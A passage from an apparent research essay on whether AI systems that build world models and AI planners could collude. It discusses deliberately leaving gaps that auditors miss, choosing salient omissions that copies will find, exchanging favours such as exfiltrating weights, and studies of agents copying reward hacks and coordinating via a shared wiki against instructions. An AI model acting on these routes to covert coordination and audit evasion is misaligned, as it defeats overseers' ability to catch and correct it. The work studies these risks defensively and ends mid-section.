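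One simple method applies to a component whose correct output is close to a linear function of its inputs. To estimate the correct output for a suspicious input, the operator picks two random points on a straight line with it, chosen so that each point by itself looks like an ordinary random input. The operator runs the component on those two points and extends the line through their outputs to the suspicious input, which the component never receives. Repeating this and taking the median protects against a few bad outputs. An attacker could change the result only by corrupting the component's outputs on so many ordinary inputs that it would fail a basic accuracy test.

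This method needs no new training data, and the number of times the operator must run the component does not grow with the number of inputs. However, extending the line magnifies errors, so with ten inputs the guarantee requires the component to be 200 times as accurate on ordinary inputs as the final answer must be. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes small decision trees, which reach an answer through a few yes-or-no questions.

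The operator can test whether the component is accurate on average, but usually has to assume that the correct function has the shape the method requires. That assumption may be reasonable for simple physics but is much less so for recognising people in images. The method's answer for each input hardly depends on what the attacker did, but it can still be wrong. For example, if braking is much worse on one unusual patch of floor, extending a line from ordinary floors will miss it. These methods can therefore remove an error planted in a component, but they cannot add a danger that the component should have included.

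### What a readable model makes easier

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies which functions an auditor can defend against backdoors. An attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer on one trigger input but almost always agrees with the original elsewhere. The auditor then gets a function and an input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the auditor can do this in the time it takes to run the tree once. For programs in general, no efficient method works under certain cryptographic assumptions. These results favour world models built from short, simple programs with as few learned components as possible.

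Requiring the world model to be code is not enough, because a builder can write code that is as hard to understand as a neural network. An operator would have to insist on a simple form, with named variables, stated ranges and a source for every number. Even then, the encouraging result about decision trees does not directly apply, because Christiano and colleagues pick the trigger at random, whereas a dishonest builder chooses its own gaps. They pick it at random because an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to hide a backdoor.

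World models may be easier to make readable than planners. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than any strategy for playing it well. An auditor who could never follow a planner's reasoning might still be able to check the world model it plans with.

An auditor who reads a world model's program is much better at finding false statements than missing ones. The auditor can check a wrong braking force by measuring it, but if the program leaves out wet floors, no line is wrong and the auditor has to think of them unprompted. This gets harder as builders come to know more than their auditors. An auditor who does find an omission still has to work out whether it was deliberate. A readable model also leaves the builder free choices, such as variable names, that could carry messages to a planner.

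### Telling a deliberate omission from a simplification

Every useful model leaves things out. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the safety specification and the use. A note such as "we ignore the effect of load on braking, which is small" could come from a careful engineer, a careless one or a saboteur. Wang and colleagues stress that errors in world models can arise with or without an attacker, and that finding the cause of an error requires telling the two cases apart.

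Omissions that disproportionately help the planner would be one sign of intent. Suppose an audit of the warehouse model finds 12 omissions, and 8 of them help the planner, meaning that correcting any one of the 8 would make its best plan slower or impossible to prove safe. Suppose also that only one in five omissions helps the planner in similar models written by engineers. If omissions are independent, the probability that at least 8 of 12 would help the planner at that rate is about 1 in 1,700, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

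The auditor has to collect these omissions without using the planner to find them. An investigation that starts from accidents will find mostly omissions that helped the planner, even if the builder was honest, because a planner seeks out errors that raise its score. The auditor also needs to compare the model with others, since honest builders may all leave out the same rare events. A careful builder would defeat the test by leaving only one gap. In this example, even an honest engineer's omission helps the planner one time in five, so a single helpful omission is weak evidence of intent, and the auditor would need to pool results from many models by the same builder.

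Another sign would be that the builder shows the missing knowledge elsewhere. The auditor could ask a fresh copy of the builder how a full load affects a robot's brakes. If the copy answers correctly every time, the builder probably did not leave out the effect from ignorance. But it may have failed to apply what it knew, as the language models in Aguilar Martín's experiment did when they kept omitting a rule after seeing counterexamples.

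A better test changes what the builder believes the model is for. Suppose 50 copies of the builder write a braking model for a driver-training simulator, and 45 include the effect of load. Another 50 get the same documents and length limit but are told that a planner will search the model for the fastest deliveries, and only 10 include the effect of load. Forgetfulness would not explain that difference. Both groups get the same length limit because a builder might otherwise have a good reason to simplify a model that a verifier has to process. If the groups did not differ, that would be weaker evidence of honesty than a difference would be of deliberate omission, because a capable builder might recognise the test.

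The operator can also make omissions harder to excuse by requiring the builder to list every simplification and estimate the largest error each could cause. An honest builder will still forget some. But if the builder states in the list that load changes the stopping distance by at most 2 percent, and estimates 100 percent when asked in another context, the auditor has a false statement to investigate as well as an omission.

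Even strong evidence of this kind would show only that the builder left the gap on purpose, not that it expected a planner to cooperate. The operator can reject the model without settling either question, since an accidental gap can hurt people just as badly. But if the gap was deliberate, the operator has to re-examine every model the builder has written, whereas after a mistake it may be enough to repair the model and look for similar errors.

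## Why a builder and a planner might cooperate, and how to remove the motive

A builder that leaves a gap in a world model risks discovery from the start, but any benefit comes later, through what a planner does. Collusion therefore needs a reason for the builder to take that risk and, if the planner notices the gap, a reason for the planner to exploit it rather than report it. An ordinary planner may exploit the gap without noticing it, so the planner's motives matter mainly for gaps that a search would miss and for planners capable enough to see that the model is wrong.

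### A shared goal, an exchange of favours, or a shared reward

The builder and the planner may want the same outcome. If both want AI systems to escape human control, and neither cares which of them brings it about, they don't need to bargain. The builder leaves a gap in the world model because it expects the planner to want to use it, and the only difficulty is choosing a gap that the planner will find. Copies of one model are the most obvious candidates for shared goals, because they start with whatever goals training gave the model. But those goals give them a common interest only if they are about the world. Just as two people who both want to be rich have separate interests, so do two copies of a model that wants a high score for itself.

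Systems with different goals might exchange favours. The builder could leave a gap in the world model that raises the planner's score, and the planner could add a step to its plan that copies the builder's weights to an outside server. The exchange is fragile because the planner acts after the builder and can take the favour without returning it. People handle that problem with contracts or repeated dealings, but a builder and a planner may work together only once.

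A shared reward can produce the same behaviour in systems with no hidden goals. Suppose developers train the builder by reinforcement learning and, because a useful world model should lead to good plans, reward it based on the profit from the best plan that the planner can prove safe. In the battery example, say that plan earns £400 a day if the model includes the extra heat, and appears to earn £900 if it doesn't. The 2,000-hour acceptance test misses the omission about 82 percent of the time. If a rejected model earns nothing, leaving out the heat brings an average reward of 0.82 × £900 = £738, against £400 for the accurate model. Training will favour the omission, and a planner rewarded for the same profit will learn to use it.

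A builder that has only learned to write simple heat equations does not leave the gap on purpose, so the gap is not yet coordinated. A more capable builder might work out why simple equations are rewarded and start choosing its omissions accordingly. Developers can avoid this by rewarding the builder for accuracy on measurements it has not seen, and never for the plans. They also have to be careful when choosing between builders, because keeping whichever one leads to the most profitable plans creates the same pressure.

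Letting the builder see the planner's score may also be risky. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make a model chase a displayed payoff, such as a balance or a dashboard score, at the expense of its real task. The habit carried over to domains held out of training.

### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can easily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) and compared the design to a human organisation. Some AI systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find problems with them. People choose a plan, and further systems carry it out and monitor it. This arrangement can produce trustworthy answers even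 if no single system is trustworthy.

Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion harder. Most of them fail, or hold only in part, when one model fills both roles:

| Condition | Builder and planner made from one model |
|---|---|
| Many systems would have to take part | Fails. There are two roles, and more copies of the same model add little |
| A single defector ruins the scheme | Holds in part. An honest planner could report the gap, but one that doesn't notice it may still exploit it |
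| The systems have different histories and opposed objectives | Fails, unless further training makes the copies very different |
| Information flows only through narrow channels | Can hold, although a world model is itself a long message |
| Each system moves once and sees little of what the others do | Holds in part. The operator can use a fresh copy for each job, but the planner sees all the builder's work |
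| The systems lack shared knowledge of their strategic situation | Mostly fails. Both copies learned the same things in pretraining, possibly including published descriptions of the design |

Drexler expected designers to meet these conditions anyway, because diverse proposers and critics give better answers. But if one model is the best available at every job, using it everywhere is convenient.

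Drexler was answering only the claim that sufficiently intelligent systems would inevitably collude. One workable arrangement in which they would not collude is enough to refute that claim, but it does not show that any given arrangement is safe. When Drexler republished the argument in 2022, a commenter raised the problem of copies. Drexler agreed that copies might give deceptive answers that support one another, and said that for some purposes designers should count several copies as a single source of information. Drexler added that limits on communication can still stop copies from coordinating when they would need to share new information. The builder's choice of gap is new information unless the planner can guess it.

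### Yudkowsky's reply and constant-sum games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, was not persuaded. In reply to the 2022 version, he asked the reader to imagine twenty systems, all much smarter than people, that would each do better if they all cooperated than if they all betrayed one another. Designers who expect such systems to choose the worse result are counting on them to miss something the designers can see. Each system could model how the others probably think, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. People could not join on the same terms, because they cannot model the AI systems well enough to know which promises to believe.

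Much of the discussion that followed was about whether the AI systems' interests conflict too much for this. In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens, so one player can gain only at another's expense and no deal benefits both. One participant argued that two AI systems with far-reaching plans for the universe are in such a game, because only one of them can have it. Another participant, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, answered that people might still switch both systems off, which changes the sums. If a system values control at 1 and anything else at 0, the payoffs are:

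| Outcome | System A | System B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The systems' total payoff is not constant. If they cooperate against people and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, compared with 0 if they are switched off. The first participant replied that people were unlikely to win in the long run, and that either system could just as well ally with people against the other. For a builder and a planner, though, the outcome in the bottom row could happen, because the operator can reject the world model and stop using both systems.

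Designers could try to create a constant-sum game by training a third system, an inspector, to oppose the builder. Suppose the inspector gains 1 point for each gap it reports and the builder loses 1. Their scores add up to zero, so they have nothing to bargain over as long as they care only about the scores. But suppose each also puts a value of 3 on something the gap would make possible. The inspector then gets 1 from reporting the gap and 3 from keeping quiet. Yudkowsky accepted that two AI systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thought that developers were nowhere near able to instil goals that precisely.

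Yudkowsky and Drexler were partly talking about different systems. Yudkowsky found it plausible that relatively weak AI systems would fail to cooperate, but asked how anyone could use them to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler answered that systems with focused abilities could still excel at engineering design and at finding weaknesses in plans. Modeling a power grid is work of that kind, so Drexler's conditions are worth meeting there even if they would not restrain a superintelligence. However, Drexler's argument gives little reassurance when there are only two roles and one model, and davidad, who found it convincing for large ensembles, agreed with Yudkowsky about games between two systems.

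Yudkowsky also thought it safer to build one AI system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem than a group of systems that monitor each other, since monitoring requires them to think about minds and deception. By that standard, a builder that models batteries is safer than one that models an economy, because modeling an economy requires modeling people.

### What copies can infer from their own choices

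Copies may have a further reason to cooperate, even if each cares only about itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time and without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing.

Causal decision theory tells a player to judge each choice by what it would cause. One player's choice cannot affect the other's, and defecting earns $2 more if the other cooperates and $1 more if the other defects, so the theory recommends defecting. Causal decision theorists give this advice even to someone playing against an exact copy of themselves. They accept that both players will get $1 when they could have had $3 each, but say that neither could have done better by choosing differently.

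Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, rejected this reasoning in a 1983 magazine column. He argued that if both players are perfectly rational and know it, they will reach the same answer. They can then earn only $3 each or $1 each, so a rational player cooperates. Hofstadter called this "superrationality" and tried the game on twenty friends, each of whom made one choice that counted against all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

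Unlike people, including Hofstadter's friends, two copies of a program reason identically if they receive the same input and use no randomness. Each copy could then treat its own choice as settling both. When the players are similar but not identical, the argument for cooperating depends on how closely their choices match. Let *q* be the probability that the other player chooses the same as I do, whichever choice I make. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* on average, and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. A causal decision theorist would still defect at any *q*, because a match between the choices does not mean that one causes the other.

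Several things lower *q* for a builder and a planner. They have different prompts, and developers may have trained one to write equations and the other to maximise profit. The planner has read the world model, while the builder had source documents that the planner may never see. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so even identical prompts can lead to different choices. Each system may also be unaware of which model the other was made from.

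The builder and the planner also face different decisions at different times. The builder decides whether to leave a gap, and the planner later decides what to do about it. Once the planner has seen the gap, it knows what the builder chose, and its own choice gives it no further evidence about the builder's. Even a planner that follows Hofstadter's reasoning then has no selfish reason to return the favour. To return it, the planner would have to reason that if copies of this model were inclined to take favours without returning them, the builder would have foreseen this and left no gap. Yudkowsky and some other decision theorists think that rational agents do keep such unspoken bargains. Researchers have directly tested whether two copies can pick the same option without communicating, but whether present models reason this way is a separate question.

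Copies that share a goal about the world don't need this reasoning to cooperate, because neither has an incentive to betray the other. Similarity can also discourage collusion. If the model is disposed to report gaps, a builder copy has good reason to expect the planner to report them.

### How readily models follow another system's example

Current models' willingness to break a rule can depend heavily on what they see other systems do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents counted as cheating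 if they made the faulty test pass by writing code to suit it.

Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether it was accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid found that most of the rise came from one sentence telling teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated with that sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

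Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid suggests that agents treat the label "accepted" as permission, or that the record shows them a method they might not have thought of. These explanations may both be right.

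The models differed a great deal. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, since other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did.

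Each of these agents could pass the test by itself, so none needed a partner, and each could see from the record exactly what to do. That is not collusion in the sense that matters for world models, where a builder that leaves a coordinated gap has to act first and trust that a planner will find it. The experiments are closer to the case of a shared reward, where systems break a rule because doing so raises their score and need no hidden goal. They also suggest that a planner that notices a gap in a world model might take the model's having passed its acceptance test as permission to use the gap, much as Vaid's agents apparently did with the label.

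The habit of cheating did not always last. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents. In these networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Starting each planner without the history of earlier projects may therefore help.

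### Paying for reports of gaps

An operator could reward the planner, or a separate inspector, for reporting gaps. Suppose a system has noticed one. Let *b* be the reward for reporting it, *G* the value to the system of what the gap makes possible, *d* the chance that someone else finds the gap if the system keeps quiet, and *L* what the system loses if that happens. Silence is worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL* on average, so the system does better by reporting if

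*b* > (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*

If *G* is 100, *L* is 20 and *d* is 0.5, the reward must exceed 40. If *d* is 0.8, a reward of 5 is enough, and if *d* is 0.9, the system does better by reporting even without a reward. Independent checks therefore greatly reduce the reward needed. But if the gap offers something worth 10,000 to the system, such as permanent freedom from human control, the reward at *d* = 0.5 must exceed 4,990, and the operator may have nothing to offer that the system values that much.

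Rewards for reporting are most promising when the systems share only a reward. If developers score the battery planner on 30 days of modelled profit, reporting the missing heat lowers its score by 30 × £500 = £15,000, so a larger bonus makes reporting the better choice. Rewards are also promising against an exchange of favours, because a planner that wants only a high score for itself can take the bonus and has no loyalty to the builder. They are weakest against a strongly held shared goal, where the system may not care about the bonus.

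During training, a bonus for reporting can make it a habit. After training, the model's weights usually stay fixed, so a bonus works only if the model already values what the operator offers. A model that learns to chase displayed payoffs, as in Che and Wu's work, might also learn to chase bonuses for reports. The operator should give the bonus only after a physical check confirms the report, for example after a spare battery overheats as predicted.

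If copies of one model fill both roles and the builder cares about their combined score, a bonus for reporting errors could lead it to plant harmless ones for the planner to report. The operator can prevent this by deducting at least as much from the builder's score as the planner gains from the report, but punishing the builder for every error gives it more reason to hide the ones it knows about.

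A separate inspector helps because it gets no reward from the plan. Several inspectors are better than one only if their decisions are reasonably independent. If ten inspectors each independently have a 30 percent chance of reporting a gap, the chance that none reports it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. If they are copies that all decide alike, the chance is still 70 percent.

Some AI systems report misconduct without a bonus, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments. In a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues, some agents in a research swarm began passing off fake proofs as real. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24 percent of the agents objected, for example by warning the others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses another incident, in which agents picked up exploits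 from one another through a message board, and notes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop it. One possible reason is that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

A report therefore has to reach someone who can reject the world model, preferably before anyone accepts it. When Vaid had an honest agent warn its team about a cheat, 20 percent of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if it was already labelled "accepted". This suggests asking the planner to search for gaps while the world model is still provisional.

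### A builder trained only to predict

Another approach is to use a builder that has no stake in what happens. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a design called Scientist AI for this kind of role. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as resting on intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

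*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest safety argument. Its predictor takes a question, such as whether a cell will exceed 55 degrees if the controller alternates rapidly for an hour, and returns a probability. Training pushes its answers towards the Bayesian posterior, what one should believe after starting from a broad prior over possible explanations of the world and updating on a fixed set of data. This posterior does not depend on how anyone will use the answer.

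A model trained on ordinary text learns to imitate people and may pick up their aims as well. Bengio and colleagues would therefore label most text in the training data as a record of what somebody claimed, and reserve plain statements of fact for such things as measurements and proofs. For example, the data would include "A manufacturer wrote that rapid alternation adds no heat," and the predictor would have to infer from all the evidence whether the claim is true.

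Training must also be "consequence-invariant". Developers may train the predictor to forecast consequences, but they may not reward, rank or select predictors because of the consequences of using their answers. If the batteries overheat, the operator may add the temperature readings to the data for a later training run, but may not choose between two versions of the builder by how well the batteries did under each. This rule excludes the reward that favoured the faulty battery model. It also excludes penalising the builder when a planner reports a gap after deployment, so an operator who wants a disinterested builder can reward only the planners that report gaps.

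Bengio and colleagues define the condition formally. Take any relabelling *σ* of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. Let *σQ* be the predictor that answers each question as *Q* would answer the relabelled question. Training is consequence-invariant if relabelling does not change how likely a training step is to lead from one predictor to another:

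*ν*(*σQₜ* | *σQₜ₋₁*) = *ν*(*Qₜ* | *Qₜ₋₁*)

Here *ν* is the probability that training takes that step. If training favoured predictors that make heads come up, it would favour tails after the relabelling, and the two sides would differ.

One of their examples shows what the symmetry can prevent. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor that steered the number to +5 would push it up from below and down from above. A predictor with the mirror symmetry cannot do this, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. But it could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry also does little to prevent steering between futures that the prior does not treat as interchangeable. A cool battery and an overheated one are not interchangeable under the laws of physics, so in that case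 the argument has to rely on training never rewarding either outcome.

### How far the safety argument covers a world model

Even without a reward for causing harm, training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at any stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by approximate training error. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. The proof is short if *C* is assumed to be finite. Showing that *C* × *R* is small is harder, and the arguments given for it are only informal.

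Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, and the predictor that should have stopped it has to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that these figures are only illustrative.

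A few errors may be enough to create a gap in a world model. The battery model lacked one source of heat, and an ordinary planner could exploit that omission. Under the same illustrative figure, 1 percent of predictors make this mistake. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, so their argument does not cover a planner that searches for them. A disinterested builder would still help, because it would not choose omissions that the acceptance test is likely to miss.

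In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that one can trust such a predictor when it is highly confident, although it may withhold some of what it knows. That withholding need not leave a gap in the world model. If somebody asks about rapid alternation and the predictor is unsure or gives no answer, the operator can include both possibilities in the world model, and the proof will then fail. The danger is that nobody asks and the model treats an unexamined possibility as impossible, so a person or another AI system still has to think of the questions.

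Several of the assumptions are hard to meet in this setting. The prior and the data must be neutral, so an AI system with its own aims must not select them. The data must also contain enough evidence of the hazard, because a perfectly honest predictor can still be wrong. The guarantee covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave interactions among several to future work. The planner is an agent, and they also offer no safety case for agents built around the predictor. They do not want to start from a pretrained language model, which may already have absorbed human aims, so an operator cannot simply make the builder from an existing frontier model. They specify what data preparation must achieve but do not yet have a complete algorithm for it.

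A more basic objection is that a system may develop goals that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that, to do harm, such a system would have to either keep making coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare, or reveal its aims in the written explanations that support its predictions. They concede that the system might have beliefs it cannot put into words, and that these would not appear in the explanations.

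The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises two further objections. The first is that an honest answer can still be dangerous, since a predictor asked how to cure cancer might describe steps that include building an agent. The second is that learning what causes what may require acting on the world. In last year's battery logs, for example, rapid alternation might have happened only on hot days, and a builder that cannot run an experiment could not tell whether the alternation or the weather heated the cells. Engineers could run the experiment and add the results to the data, but they would have to know it was needed. A commenter replied that a predictor can learn a good deal about causes from the order of events and from what people write about them.

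Time may be a larger obstacle. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about the design, reports that critics worry Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because frontier AI is advancing so quickly and is so expensive to match. Bengio believes Scientist AI need not cost more than current methods. Until it exists, developers can at least apply the rule about consequences when they further train an ordinary builder. That would remove the shared reward, but not any goals that the builder and the planner both acquired in pretraining.

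## How copies of a model can coordinate without communicating

To collude through a gap in the world model, a builder and a planner have to settle on the same gap. If it is too rare for an ordinary search to find, the builder has to pick one omission out of many and the planner has to look for that one, without any communication between them. People are surprisingly good at this kind of problem, and copies of a language model are often better.

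### Schelling points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate without communicating. In one game, two players each call heads or tails, and both win a prize if their calls match. The payoffs give no reason to prefer either side of the coin, so players who considered nothing else would match only half the time. But most people call heads, which makes heads the right call. Similarly, two strangers who have to meet in a city but cannot communicate might both go to the main railway station at noon. Such a choice is called a Schelling point, and the quality that makes it stand out is called salience.

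Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people match only because they happen to have the same favourites. They asked some people simply to pick an answer and rewarded others for giving the same answer as a partner. The second group agreed more often, so people must also think about what the other person will choose. The experimenters distinguished three kinds of salience:

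- An answer has primary salience if it comes to mind when nobody is trying to match.
- It has secondary salience if a player expects it to come to the partner's mind.
- It has Schelling salience if some rule singles it out, whether or not anyone would think of it first. Someone whose favourite number is 7 might choose 1 in a matching game, because 1 is where counting starts.

The philosopher David Lewis discussed another source of salience, precedent, in *Convention* (1969). If a phone call drops and the caller rang back last time, both people will expect the caller to ring back again. Precedent requires some shared history, whereas heads can stand out to two people who have never played before.

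### Choosing an omission that a copy would look for

Suppose the builder of the battery model is trying to leave a gap for a planner it expects to be a copy of itself. It could list the omissions that would probably pass the acceptance test and that a profitable plan could use, then predict which one a copy would look for first. A copy trying to match the builder's choice would face the same problem, so the builder might prefer an omission that some simple rule picks out, such as the one that raises profit the most.

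The planner can reason in the other direction, inferring where a copy of itself would have left a gap and checking that part of the world model against its knowledge of batteries. If it considers rapid alternation and the world model predicts no extra heat, it has found the gap.

The two systems may also match without any of this reasoning, if the same omission is the first to occur to both (primary salience). A match therefore doesn't prove that they were trying to cooperate.

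The builder, unlike people calling heads or tails, also needs a choice that won't stand out to an auditor. A failed cooling pump would be a poor choice because an engineer would check for it straight away.

Precedent could help the copies coordinate. If the planner has seen earlier world models by the same builder, and all of them ignored the effects of rapid switching, it has a reason to look for the same omission in the next one. An operator can withhold those earlier models from the planner but has less control over examples that both copies read in pretraining.

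### The probability of a match

Let *p*(*t*) be the probability that the builder chooses omission *t*, and *q*(*t*) the probability that the planner looks for it. If they choose independently, they both land on *t* with probability *p*(*t*) × *q*(*t*). Adding this up over all the options gives

probability of a match = Σ *p*(*t*) *q*(*t*)

Suppose there are 50 usable omissions. If both systems choose one at random, they match 2 percent of the time. If they are copies that each put 60 percent on the same favourite and spread the rest evenly over the other 49, they match with probability 0.6² + 49 × (0.4/49)², or about 36 percent. Almost all of this comes from the favourite. If they are different models with different favourites, they match with probability 2 × 0.6 × (0.4/49) + 48 × (0.4/49)², or about 1.3 percent, slightly less often than if they chose at random.

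A planner can improve on these figures by first checking the omission it considers most likely, instead of choosing at random. A copy of the builder then finds the gap on its first check 60 percent of the time. With ten checks, the copy finds it about 67 percent of the time, while a planner that considers a different omission most likely finds it about 19 percent of the time. With 50 checks, both are certain to find it. Similarity therefore matters most when each check takes a lot of resources or when there are far too many possible gaps to check them all.

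The operator can use the same preferences to find the gap. If 60 percent of copies would choose the same gap, and the operator asks 20 fresh copies where they would leave one, at least one is almost certain to name it. This assumes that the copies answer the operator as they would answer one another, but a copy protecting the gap would answer differently.

### Two-player games between language models

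Language models have strong shared favourites. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 301 people and 16 language models 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Some prompts asked only for an answer. Others said another player was answering too, and offered a reward for giving the same answer or a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

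| Players | No reason to match | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Two copies of a model with no reason to match agreed almost twice as often as two people who were trying to. Rewarding the copies for matching raised their rate of agreement by 14 percentage points. This increase probably understates the effect of strategy, because only the prompts offering a reward included an instruction to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the prompt without a reward, agreement between copies fell to 45 percent.

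The models also changed their answers to match. The number 1 made up 6 percent of their answers when they had no reason to match, and 79 percent when they did. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy raised agreement by less than 2 points. Hiding from a planner which model wrote the world model may therefore do little to prevent a match.

Copies still gave the same answer 27 percent of the time when the prompt rewarded different answers, so an operator can't rely on telling two copies to think differently. Giving the copies different human personas lowered agreement, as did making their word choice more random. A builder and a planner receive different prompts and documents, which may also lower agreement.

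*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on questions with a short list of options. The models often matched each other's answers at least as well as people did, and models from the same developer's series agreed more than a mixed group. But the models did badly on some questions where people could rely on culture. For example, given five times of the week, people who were trying to match mostly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers.

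Some of the models' choices would be hard for a person to predict. For example, many chose 1979 from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 because it is the only prime number. A dishonest builder would similarly want an omission that stands out to a copy for a reason an auditor would not think of.

More reasoning did not help the models choose the same answer. At higher reasoning settings, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the lists. With a high reasoning setting and a prompt about local culture, it often chose 1978 because Nottingham's football club won the league that year. More reasoning can produce reasons for different answers, so a builder that reasons more is not necessarily easier for its copies to predict.

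### A quiz with a hidden meeting place

In those games, matching broke no rule. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) studied whether copies would coordinate against an instruction, and how the number of copies affects this. Its game imitates an incident in which thousands of AI agents used a public wiki to trade answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

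All the copies take the same four-question quiz at the same time. Each question asks what share of workers in a US state have construction jobs. The correct answers are random numbers, so no copy can know them from training. Each copy's private notes contain two of the four answers, arranged so that half of the copies have the answer to each question and half need it.

The copies share a wiki. In each round, a copy may write on one page and then read one page before it answers the question. The wiki has no search function and no list of pages, so a copy can find a page only by typing its exact title. The prompt says anyone taking the quiz can edit the wiki, but it doesn't mention that the other players are copies. It also forbids sharing answers or using anyone else's.

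Suppose a copy that has the answer for Kansas posts it under "Kansas construction occupation share". A copy that needs the answer will find it only by picking the same title. Tan and colleagues count each copy that needs an answer in a round as one chance to collude. The collusion rate is the share of these chances in which the copy reads another copy's value and answers correctly.

The average rate over five models rose from 17 percent with 2 copies to 39 percent with 16 and 56 percent with 128. Four of the models were sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and the fifth was Google's Gemma 3 27B. They differed widely:

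| Model | Collusion rate, 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies | Two copies choose the same title | Copies post an answer they hold (16 copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% | 30% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% | 21% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% | 36% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% | 64% | 62% |

Copies of Qwen3-32B were about as good at choosing the same title as copies of the smaller Qwen3 models, but they hardly ever posted anything. Collusion requires copies both to make the same choice and to act on it. Copies of Qwen3-4B posted readily, but many posted made-up numbers, and they often ignored correct values that they found.

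### Why larger groups colluded more

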